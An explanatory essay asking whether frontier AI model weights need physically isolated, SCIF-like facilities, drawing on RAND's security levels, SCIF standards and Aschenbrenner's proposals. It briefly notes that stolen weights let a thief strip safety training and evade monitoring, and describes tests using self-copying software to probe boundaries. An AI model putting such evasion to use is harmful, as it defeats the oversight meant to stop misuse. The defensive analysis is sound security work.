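# Does protecting the most valuable AI model weights require physically isolated, SCIF-like facilities?

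## Model weights, state attackers and secure facilities

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, many billions of them in a large language model, saved as a file. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models over the internet, which makes the file an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Some security researchers and strategists think only physical isolation will keep the weights from a determined state. They propose something like a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), the kind of room or building where the US government handles its most closely held intelligence. Others would isolate only the weights, or seal them inside special hardware with a narrow connection to the outside. Still others think isolation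 is ineffective or too expensive.

### What a thief gains

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting training data and years of work on better methods. A rival rebuilding such weights would need all of this, while a thief needs only chips to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights themselves may reveal. Running GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the money spent on training it would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are old figures for old models, but one file can hold most of the value of a training run because running a copy costs so much less than making the model.

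The loss is also permanent, because the owner cannot recall a copy. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had permanently leaked by 2024, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Stealing a model's weights differs from misusing the model through the company's normal service. A customer who uses the company's interface (its API) only exchanges text with the model while the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. A thief can run the model on private machines with nobody watching and can also strip out its safety training, as Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry group on defending AI data centres, pointed out in the talk *Security*. So a more secure building doesn't stop a customer from talking a model into helping with a crime, and someone who has the weights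 can bypass the service's filters. Distillation, which RAND counts as a threat to weights, falls between theft and misuse because the attacker uses answers obtained through the service to train a new model that imitates the old one. Isolation stops this only by closing the service as well.

Model weights are easier to defend because the files are so large. RAND assumed that they run to terabytes and are growing. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and a covert transfer is harder to hide. Algorithmic secrets, the methods and know-how behind a model, can be revealed in a short chat or by a glimpse of a screen. They can also be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in RAND's follow-up study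 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The case for isolating whole research teams rests largely on protecting these secrets, so it should not be used to support arguments about weights alone.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

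| Class | Attacker | Assumed scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
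| OC4 | Standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people with mixed skills, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

Few companies plan for the kind of operation in the bottom row. RAND assumes that the thousand people involved have skills years ahead of anything public, in physical operations and recruiting informants as well as in hacking, and that their state gives them legal cover and access it has built up over decades. Even the most capable states mount only a handful of such operations. By contrast, a leading cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. That is consistent with a press report, cited by RAND, that US spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber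 operations in 2011.

Numbers like these matter because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a one-in-fifty chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts works is roughly 87 per cent.

The hedged wording in the table's last cell is RAND's. RAND says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. RAND does not promise that any set of measures, including isolation, will keep OC5 attackers out.

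All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, AI companies and the security industry, listed 38 ways to attack, and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company, on a scale of 1 to 5. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it counters scored above 1. The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3. They agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, the classes against which isolation would have to prove useful. They disagreed most about attacks through stray signals and about how freely states can use "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. RAND also warns that its scores may be too low, partly because most advanced state operations never become public.

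### What a SCIF is

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for SCIFs. Its 2010 directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, better known as ICD 705, requires agencies to process, store, use and discuss sensitive compartmented information only in an accredited SCIF.

The Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires a continuous perimeter that includes the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, doors and windows. The perimeter must resist forced and covert entry, and must show visible damage if somebody gets through. An alarm system must detect any unauthorised person who enters or tries to enter.

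Much of the rest is ordinary building work. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) suggests walls with three layers of wallboard, sealed so that a listener outside cannot make out even loud speech. An automatic entry system must use two of three checks (badge, code and biometric scan) and may admit the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 tries. Smartphones count as high-risk devices, but an official may approve government-owned or contractor-owned ones for official business once countermeasures have reduced the risk to low. Visitors without a security clearance have an escort at all times.

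TEMPEST is the study of how to spy through stray signals and how to prevent it. Working computers give off faint radio waves, sounds and fluctuations on the power line, and a well-equipped eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from them. The usual protections are shielded walls and filtered power lines. The 2010 standard called for radio shielding only where a government specialist judged it necessary.

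The rules have since tightened, but accounts differ on how. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), written by lawyers, describes a 2025 overhaul of ICD 705 that requires radio shielding and TEMPEST measures generally, so that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), written by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes a January 2025 memorandum that gives every SCIF until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. Both may describe the same change, since the 2010 directive let older sites continue under the rules of their last accreditation, and ending that allowance would explain much of the rebuilding. Fisher says a compliant area costs several times as much as ordinary office space, and Stolley and colleagues say accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months.

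An AI company cannot create a SCIF on its own, because planning starts with sponsorship by a government accrediting official. The rules are also meant for classified intelligence, which a company's own weights ordinarily are not. A developer acting alone can copy the walls, locks and procedures but not the accreditation, so "SCIF-like" is the more accurate term.

An accredited SCIF can still have network connections, which is a common source of confusion. The 2021 specifications devote a chapter to the telephones, unclassified computers and video equipment inside a SCIF, and to protecting the cables that carry intelligence from one SCIF to another.

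### Four things "isolation" can mean

People who want to isolate weights may mean an *air gap*, where a system has no network link to outside networks. The term is unclear without saying what is being isolated, because a company might air-gap the machines that store the weights, a whole data centre, or an entire research network including the staff's computers, and these are very different undertakings. An air gap is also not an absolute barrier, as RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

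Or they may mean a *capped link*, where a connection exists and hardware restricts what crosses it. An output-rate limit caps how much data can leave in a given time, which hinders a thief moving terabytes far more than a customer who needs a paragraph of text. A data diode lets data travel one way only. If it points inward, new data and software can enter but nothing can leave. An outward-pointing diode blocks an intruder's commands but still allows files out. A diode alone is not enough for a service that takes questions and returns answers, because the service needs traffic both ways. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 sites that run finished models, combines diodes with strict partitions inside the system and mathematically verified rules for what passes between them.

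A *guarded and shielded building* protects against different threats, such as burglars, planted devices and stray signals. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or radio emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Disconnecting the hardware from the network does not prevent those measurements.

Security also depends on *vetted people*. Background checks, clearances and need-to-know rules are meant to reduce the risk from insiders with authorized access, whom walls and data diodes won't stop.

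A site can have any of these protections without the others. Two SCIFs joined by a protected cable have walls and cleared staff, but neither is air-gapped. A commercial data centre that meets RAND's SL2 has guards and a visitors' log, but its servers accept connections from anywhere on the internet. A computer with no network connection in an unlocked office has an air gap but none of the other protections.

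### How well AI companies protect weights now

Outsiders have little information about security at AI companies. According to IAPS, no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, and most AI companies have no duty to report a break-in. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

The most specific public estimate is informal. In May 2025, Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force put most leading companies at the end of SL2 and on the way to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further back. This may be generous. Thiergart added that weights were still sometimes kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and a company that allows this has not finished SL2, because RAND's benchmark for that level confines weights to servers.

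More recent work suggests the same, though it does not measure any company directly. Writing about algorithmic secrets in 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower levels' measures and could likely begin on the third level today. IAPS judges that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. None of these sources places a company at SL5.

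Pressure to improve comes mostly from the companies' own promises. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Bengio and colleagues also report that state-linked groups now use AI tools in their cyber operations.

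### Three senses of "requires"

Whether protecting weights requires a SCIF-like facility is three separate questions. Each has to be answered for a particular attacker, because the measures needed against an OC5 attacker may be excessive against an OC3 attacker.

Isolation may be *necessary*, meaning that without it the attacker will sooner or later get the weights. One connected system that held out against OC5 would refute this, but its owner could hardly be sure it had, because so many state operations stay hidden. Isolation may be *sufficient*, meaning that it will keep the attacker out without other security measures. This is easier to test, because every known breach of an isolated network is evidence against it. And isolation may be *worthwhile*, which depends on how much damage a theft would do, how soon a newer model would make the stolen one obsolete, and how much research and revenue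 the owner would give up.

Whether isolation is necessary, whether it is sufficient and whether it is worth buying are separate questions. Isolation could be necessary against a top-priority state operation and still fail because of one recruited employee. It could also be neither necessary nor sufficient but still worth the money, if it makes theft slow and expensive enough that most attackers give up.

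Experts also switch between these senses. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists about guarding algorithmic secrets, some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded, compartmented buildings were necessary or good value, while those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential for defending against states. The two groups disagreed less than they seemed to about measures that would badly disrupt a company's work. Some stressed the need for strong security and others its drawbacks, but neither side generally disputed the other's point.

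## What RAND's two highest security levels ask for

People on both sides of the argument over isolation cite RAND's 2024 report, and later work has borrowed its vocabulary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to set requirements for data centres built to the top level, takes its name and its description of the attacker from RAND. RAND's position on isolation is more qualified than either side's summary of it.

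### How RAND drew up the levels

RAND used published literature mainly to show that particular attacks had happened, and interviews as a primary source for its lists of defences. Of the 32 people it interviewed (its conclusion says 31), 18 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, six were government national security staff specialising in information security, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. That mix gives good coverage of how AI companies operate, but RAND probably had to rely on a handful of people for information about top-priority state operations.

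RAND drafted the lists, showed them to the experts and revised them over several rounds, looking for a reasonable compromise where the experts disagreed. It warns that not everyone it consulted necessarily supported every measure in the report.

For each level, RAND gives a "benchmark", a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for stopping the matching class of attacker. RAND calls the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and accepts that a company might reach the same level with somewhat different measures. It also leaves open which models, if any, warrant SL4 or SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the 2024 levels unchanged for weights and add a companion framework for algorithmic secrets, which likewise estimates what protection an organisation would probably need to keep a given secret from a given attacker. RAND's inclusion of isolation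 at SL5 is therefore an expert estimate that a defence against OC5 would need it, made when nobody had built and tested such a system.

The levels are cumulative, and isolation first appears below the top two, as an option at SL3. At that level, staff may work with the weights only in ways that make copying difficult, and RAND gives three examples. They can use software that the security team has vetted. They can run any code on a machine whose total output stays below, say, 1 per cent of the weights' size in a year. Or they can work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND finds the isolated room promising for the most flexible kinds of research but expensive and hard to scale.

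### SL4: separate storage with a managed connection

At SL4, the weights may be kept only in what RAND calls a protected setup, which is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined and managed connections. The setup can be a single device or a whole data centre, in which case the data centre must be separated from everything else, including the company's own offices. RAND suspected that an ordinary cloud service could not meet this requirement, though a more specialised one might.

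SL4 is therefore compatible with selling access to a model, and most of the work goes into controlling the connection. Hardware has to cap every continuous flow of data out of the protected setup, for example through cables with limited bandwidth. The total across all the connections must stay below some fraction of the weights' size per year. RAND suggests 5 per cent and adds that setting the figure properly needs more research. (How long a thief would need under such a cap is a separate calculation, which depends on the size of the model.)

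Everything that crosses the boundary also passes through purpose-built hardware. RAND envisions simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code and accept only requests for an answer from the model or, where necessary, for further training. Ordinary servers and firewalls are not enough because an OC4 attacker may hold many zero-days at once, so RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Inside the boundary, staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi modules, and take out the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Logs leave through a data diode to a separate network so that an intruder cannot edit them.

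SL4 also includes confidential computing, "when available". The weights stay encrypted under a key that never leaves the protected region of the chip, and only audited code may run there. RAND added "when available" because the versions for AI chips were still immature in 2024 and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

SL4 requires only modest shielding. Machines that hold the weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, be in view of a window, or be against a thin wall next to an untrusted space. RAND says SL4 does not require the full TEMPEST protection that a SCIF-like facility would provide. A cloud provider would still have to give the company's hardware at least its own room.

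Much of the SL4 list concerns the organisation rather than the machines. It includes a security team of about 100 people, at least ten with hands-on experience of capable state attackers, that can veto product decisions. Employees with direct access to the weights go through a reliability programme comparable to the one for people who handle US nuclear weapons. Testers check whether the boundary of the protected setup still holds by placing software inside that keeps trying to copy itself out to the internet.

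Finally, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. A bandwidth-limited cable plausibly qualifies, since it would still slow down a thief who had taken over every computer behind it. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the whole system as having failed if any layer fails.

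### SL5: an isolated network or a sealed device

Under the detailed SL5 requirements in RAND's appendix, each copy of the weights must meet one of two conditions, which RAND labels alternatives A and B. These requirements are looser than RAND's overview of SL5, which lists "extreme isolation of weight storage (completely isolated network)" and so seems to require an air gap for every copy.

*Option A* is a completely isolated network. Information leaves it rarely, and only after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. The information must be encrypted and carried on easily destroyed media that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights; RAND suggests optical discs. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month across all routes, including paper documents.

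*Option B* keeps the weights in an SL4-style protected setup, including its managed connections, but stores them inside a new kind of device modelled on the HSM. Banks and internet authorities already use HSMs to guard encryption keys. RAND's version would hold the weights and run or fine-tune the model on request, but it would have no function for releasing the weights. The hardware would enforce these limits, and a tamper-proof case would protect it from physical attack.

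RAND expects companies to use both. They would use the isolated network for training and for any research that needs to read the weights directly, such as some work on how models function internally. The sealed devices would run the model in production, whether for the public, for the company's own staff or at a customer's site. If the devices cannot handle the original training run, staff would load the finished weights into them inside the isolated network, and no other storage may then carry the weights out.

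RAND ranks the sealed device (option B) above the isolated network. It suggests that the device is "far more robust" than the other approaches in the report, partly because no one, even working with others, could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations. It also thinks the devices would better withstand physical attacks and configuration mistakes. RAND's report is therefore weak support for the claim that a complete air gap is the strongest protection for weights.

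However, the device in this ranking did not exist, as far as RAND knew, and RAND left basic design questions open: whether one device may copy its weights to another, how many chips would stay synchronized during training, and how to stop an attacker from inferring the weights from the model's answers. These open questions are hard to reconcile with RAND's statement elsewhere that it avoided measures that depend on novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. Isolated networks, by contrast, have long been used in government. Option B also relies on other measures, such as filters on questions and answers, to address misuse through the normal service.

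RAND does not use the word "completely" quite consistently. One SL5 measure permits external connections to the completely isolated network for production-critical uses, but requires everyone else to work with the system locally and in person. RAND most likely wanted to leave some room for serving customers, but it did not explain how such a connection fits with option A.

### What SL5 takes from the SCIF

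Whichever option a company chooses, RAND asks that any system that contains or can access the weights have protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/SCI material. It refers companies to the government's technical specifications for building SCIFs and advises them to consult the relevant agencies for other details. It does not ask for government accreditation, which a private developer could not get on its own.

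This requirement covers the production machines as well as the training site. A data centre that served customers from sealed devices would have both an outside connection and SCIF-grade protection, which the SCIF rules allow. At SL5, RAND therefore asks for SCIF-grade protection for every system holding weights, but complete network isolation only for copies outside a sealed device, and it asks for neither at SL4.

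The remaining measures become stricter between the two levels in ways that would change daily work:

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Guards and digital systems on every route; no one or two people can get in without further approval | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works with the system alone |
| Equipment checks | Continuing checks for signs of compromise | Frequent searches (weekly, for example) for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables |
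| Stray signals and timing | Protection from eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks | Added noise and delays on outside connections; running time that reveals nothing about the weights |
| Software | Only reviewed programs may run, unless there is an important business need | Only programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| When security and service conflict | Security comes before speed and flexibility | No security rule gives way, even if the service is down |

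Some SL5 measures would give executives and staff who handle sensitive material guards and counterintelligence support, making it harder for a foreign intelligence service to threaten them. Other measures accept the loss of data to preserve secrecy. If a company loses a key that protects the weights, it must have no back-up way to recover what it encrypted.

RAND's later study, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, is stricter about algorithmic secrets than the 2024 report is about weights. It puts radio shielding and acoustically isolated rooms at its fourth level, one level below where the 2024 report puts full shielding for weights. At its fifth level, the most closely guarded secrets stay in completely isolated networks and shielded, compartmented facilities, and nobody works on them remotely. The study has no counterpart to the sealed device, presumably because a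 machine can run a model without showing anyone its weights, whereas a researcher has to see an idea to work on it. The 2026 study offers much more support for isolating whole research teams than the 2024 report does.

### What RAND thought achievable

RAND (2024) judged in its summary that protecting models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". Developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years, or until about 2029 if work had started immediately. The main text makes a narrower claim, that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles were not then enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

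Both sentences describe the tools of 2024, so neither proves that a connected system can't be secured, and RAND went on to propose new tools for such a system in option B. RAND also said that SL5 as a whole, which includes the isolated network, was "currently not possible". A company that isolated its network would not have reached SL5, because it would still have lacked the verified hardware, the trusted suppliers and the eight layers. RAND thought that achieving SL5 would probably take help from the national security community.

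Sella Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, wrote in a later essay that the United States would still be years away from protecting these systems if its security depended on them tomorrow. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Nevo argued that no existing facility could make full use of a leading model and also defend it from a top-priority state operation. Nevo wanted the government to start with small pilot sites that run finished models, then build full-scale SL5 data centres with private partners for tens of billions of dollars. Nevo also proposed output caps and vetted interfaces for access to the weights. The essay gives air-gapped networks as an example of what the most flexible kinds of access to highly sensitive material would need, not as a requirement for everything.

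### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about whether the listed measures would provide the security RAND intended. RAND reports that some thought the SL3 measures were enough to keep out every class of attacker, which would make the SL4 boundary and the SL5 air gap unnecessary. Others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, in which case isolation is not sufficient and perhaps nothing is. RAND's benchmark is a compromise, and because RAND does not report how many experts took each position, it is unclear which view had the most support.

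Experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. One was cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure without a drastic cut, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's own limits, which begin at SL3, depend on the kind of access: up to 100 people may run their own code on a machine with capped output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights in an isolated room, and up to 20 may make copies.

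In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo argued for giving few people access to the weights. Suppose that 50 employees can read the full weights, and that the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that at least one of them leaks is then about 64 per cent. The 98 per cent is only an illustration (Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 people that well), and the calculation treats each employee's decision as independent of the others. It also assumes that anyone who can read the weights can take them away. The isolated room, vetted interfaces and output caps are meant to prevent that, so the number of people a company can safely admit depends a good deal on what they can carry out. RAND similarly says that tighter interfaces can greatly reduce the trade-off between security and productivity.

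RAND describes a heated debate over output-rate limits. Supporters thought them incredibly useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work. Critics said that they were ineffective and that no company could impose them without badly harming legitimate use. The dispute matters because the cap is one of the main defenses against bulk theft through an SL4 system's outside connection. If the caps do not work, the argument for removing the connection altogether becomes stronger. If they get in the way of ordinary work, the isolated network has the same problem, because it is also capped, at 50 gigabytes a month.

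The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the need for well-built security foundations and confidential computing, neither of which concerns isolation. Security foundations are the basic systems that let a security team see and control what happens on its network. The experts regarded confidential computing as the next strategic step for protecting weights and as feasible in the near term.

The experts also agreed more about which measures belonged in each list than about which provided most of the protection. An expert could accept the isolated network as part of SL5 and still think that vetting staff or reducing the number of copies of the weights mattered more. RAND's lists therefore cannot show how much protection isolation would add by itself. The record of attacks on isolated networks is better evidence for that.

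## The case for moving the whole research programme into isolated facilities

The most demanding proposal would put the machines that train a model, the machines that run it and the researchers inside guarded, isolated sites. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who devoted a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* to security. He is concerned with AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, and with the superintelligence that might follow. He concedes that GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the methods behind them.

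The idea has also had official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 the commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese espionage against AI companies is already serious but well short of an all-out effort, because China's leaders do not yet expect AGI. Once they do, he expects AI to become the top target of every intelligence agency, with billions of dollars, thousands of staff and even special forces devoted to stealing it. In RAND's terms, AI companies would then face OC5 attackers.

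The most damaging theft would be of a model that can do AI research by itself. A country that stole its weights could run many copies, automate its own research and wipe out a rival's lead, however far behind it had been. Aschenbrenner values that lead partly because it allows time for safety work. A country that was one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control.

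On this argument, algorithmic secrets need protection sooner than weights because companies are developing the methods for future systems now. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed about threefold a year, and RAND cites nearly the same rate. Four years at that rate would reduce it about a hundredfold. By comparison, he thinks US export controls raise the cost of computing for Chinese companies perhaps threefold.

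Proponents also claim that only a state can provide this protection. A government can vet people intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, defend a data centre with soldiers and draw on the National Security Agency (NSA), which knows how other states attack. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably still steal the weights even after a private company's crash security programme. The expert thought that only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10%.

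Finally, isolating the research takes years because it requires new hardware, different computing cluster designs and repeated testing. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model must either continue and let China steal it, or stop and risk losing the lead. Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow research, perhaps by a tenth, but thinks the security is worth the delay.

In mid-2024 he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders have no good way to check whether he was right, because a successful theft of this kind would leave little public trace.

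### What he would isolate

Aschenbrenner says that he has never worked in classified security and refers readers to RAND for a fuller account. His own list includes:

- data centres with no outside network link, guarded like the most secure military bases
- SCIFs as the workplace for all research staff
- security clearances, integrity tests and constant monitoring
- approval from more than one person before any code runs
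- confidential computing, and close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
- strict limits on outside software, and networks that meet the rules for Top Secret/SCI material
- continual test attacks by the NSA or a similar body

Aschenbrenner wants the clusters that run finished models to have the same protection as the training clusters. He expects them to be much larger than the training clusters. He also thinks companies will be under great pressure to use them for automated research, so the most valuable weights will end up there too. RAND would allow an outside connection at such sites if the weights were kept in a sealed device. Aschenbrenner wants better hardware encryption but would not rely on it, because attackers regularly defeat such encryption by measuring stray signals from the hardware.

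A cluster with no outside link cannot sell answers over the internet. *The Project*, a later chapter of the series, mainly proposes postponing commercial use. Military uses would come first, and companies would turn to civilian ones once the danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers before it built the 707 airliner. This plan is very different from how AI companies do business today, and the case for air-gapping every serving cluster depends on accepting this delay.

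The argument for SCIFs also covers more people than its premises justify. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and he expects a core team of a few hundred to move to a secure location. Either group would be much easier to house in a SCIF than "all research personnel".

### New sites and their limits

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes many of the same recommendations. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of such a site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

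Sabotage can make theft easier because, with the secure site out of action, the owner must either stop work while rivals catch up or carry on at a less secure site, where the weights are easier to steal. Harris and Harris conclude that a country in an AI race cannot protect its weights without also protecting its buildings. They add that the argument fails if nobody is racing. The argument also supports guards and barriers more than it supports an air gap. They say the fix for this particular attack would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars.

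Harris and Harris recommend building new data centres far from cities and moving research, including work on algorithms, into facilities that can resist eavesdropping. Intelligence agencies would help design the buildings and the AI chips from the start. Several teams were studying whether existing data centres could reach the necessary standard, and their preliminary conclusion was that they could not. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly need new buildings.

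Moving to an isolated facility would not remove a back door that was already in the equipment. Harris and Harris point out that one Taiwanese company makes about 70 per cent of the small chips that supervise a server even when its main processor is off. They want the United States to make as many of these parts as it can, though they admit this would take years.

They think perfect security is impossible, so part of their aim is to make attacks traceable enough for the United States to retaliate. They consider the ordinary government clearance process too slow and would use private background checks instead. They worry that researchers may refuse to move somewhere remote and live under surveillance, but suspect that many of the best would accept. They also think a country that lost its weights might keep some advantage by having more chips to run the same model, which would weaken Aschenbrenner's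 claim that theft would erase a lead.

Their evidence is hard to weigh because most of their sources are anonymous and long passages are blacked out. The missing passages include the support for their most striking technical claim, that some states might be able to extract weights directly from stray signals. They do describe a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small model from its power use, but that is much easier than copying terabytes of weights.

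AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says an AI Manhattan Project would need fortress-like data centres modelled on SCIFs, with their own servers, no outside connection and checks on every component. It also gives reasons to doubt that the project could recruit the researchers it needs. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many might not pass a background check. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University, thought that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

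RAND's Nevo told AI Frontiers that putting a whole organisation in a SCIF was "very, very far from what's actually being suggested" at SL5, since most work at an AI company doesn't require reading the full weights. So RAND's 2024 report, which Aschenbrenner calls the best public resource, does not support everything on his list, and his case for confining researchers has to rest on protecting algorithmic secrets.

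Nevo also made one of the better arguments for isolation, which is that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. Cryptographers have decades of experience showing that a device can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, and AI developers have nothing comparable. But Nevo was describing the defences of 2025, which leaves open whether better ones are possible.

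### From breached companies to a government site

Aschenbrenner supports his claim about the state with a list of past hacks by intelligence agencies and others, such as altering Google's source code and breaking into any iPhone using only its phone number. But several of the victims were governments. Attackers got into an air-gapped atomic weapons programme, took 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and slipped malicious code into software updates used by US agencies. So although the list is good evidence that the attackers are formidable, it does little to show that governments resist them better than companies do.

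The theft of the clearance files is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he lists vetting among the powers a state would bring. A foreign intelligence service with those files knows who holds a clearance and what investigators learned about them. But the thieves took the files from ordinary connected systems, so the breach is stronger evidence about how the government runs its offices than about SCIFs.

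The NSA itself lost a large number of secret documents in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, took them. Anne Neuberger, who later became the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the NSA then began to treat every insider as a possible risk. It monitored staff for unusual behaviour and required two people to approve sensitive actions. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since few companies have learned as much from a loss on that scale, but the NSA learned these lessons only after the documents were taken.

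The evidence about companies has a similar gap. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company left two flaws unrepaired for months that together would have let someone steal its most valuable weights unnoticed. That is alarming, but a company could fix both flaws without moving anyone into a SCIF. Many of the stories about poor security at AI companies show that companies have neglected basic measures, not that a company with good security would still lose its weights to an OC5 attacker.

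Aschenbrenner's main evidence for that stronger claim is the estimate from the unnamed expert, who did not publish any reasoning. The claim is still plausible, because a company cannot imprison a spy and does not know which attack methods the government keeps classified.

RAND expected SL5 to require a government's help, but a government can help without running the site. It can brief companies on threats, test their defences, give their staff security clearances and guard their buildings while the companies keep running the research. Harris and Harris recommend much of this whether or not a national project goes ahead. The SL5 Task Force, which has more than 50 participants by the Institute for Security and Technology's count, already brings AI companies and national security figures together to plan such defences. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed,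 some of them government officials, thought the government would be bad at running an AI project day to day.

Aschenbrenner does not insist on a government-run site either. He expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the state. There is therefore a strong case for state help against OC5, but only a weak one for a government-run site, even among people who favour isolation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also warns that a single project with poor security could damage national security more than the status quo does.

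### The objection that secrecy feeds the race

Some critics accept that weights need protection but object to treating AI as a contest for national survival. They draw on securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority declares an existential threat and an audience accepts the claim. Secrecy, emergency spending and other extraordinary measures then become acceptable. A threat to all of humanity gives governments a reason to hold back together, whereas a threat to the nation gives each a reason to get ahead.

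Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that a government project will happen whether people like it or not, as a prediction. The critics reply that making such predictions helps bring them about. If US officials build fortified sites and call them part of a race, China has a reason to build its own, and neither side can easily see whether the other is being careful. The history of the atomic bomb gives this some support. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after it learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. Its 1946 plan for international control failed partly because it already had the weapon and the Soviet Union did not.

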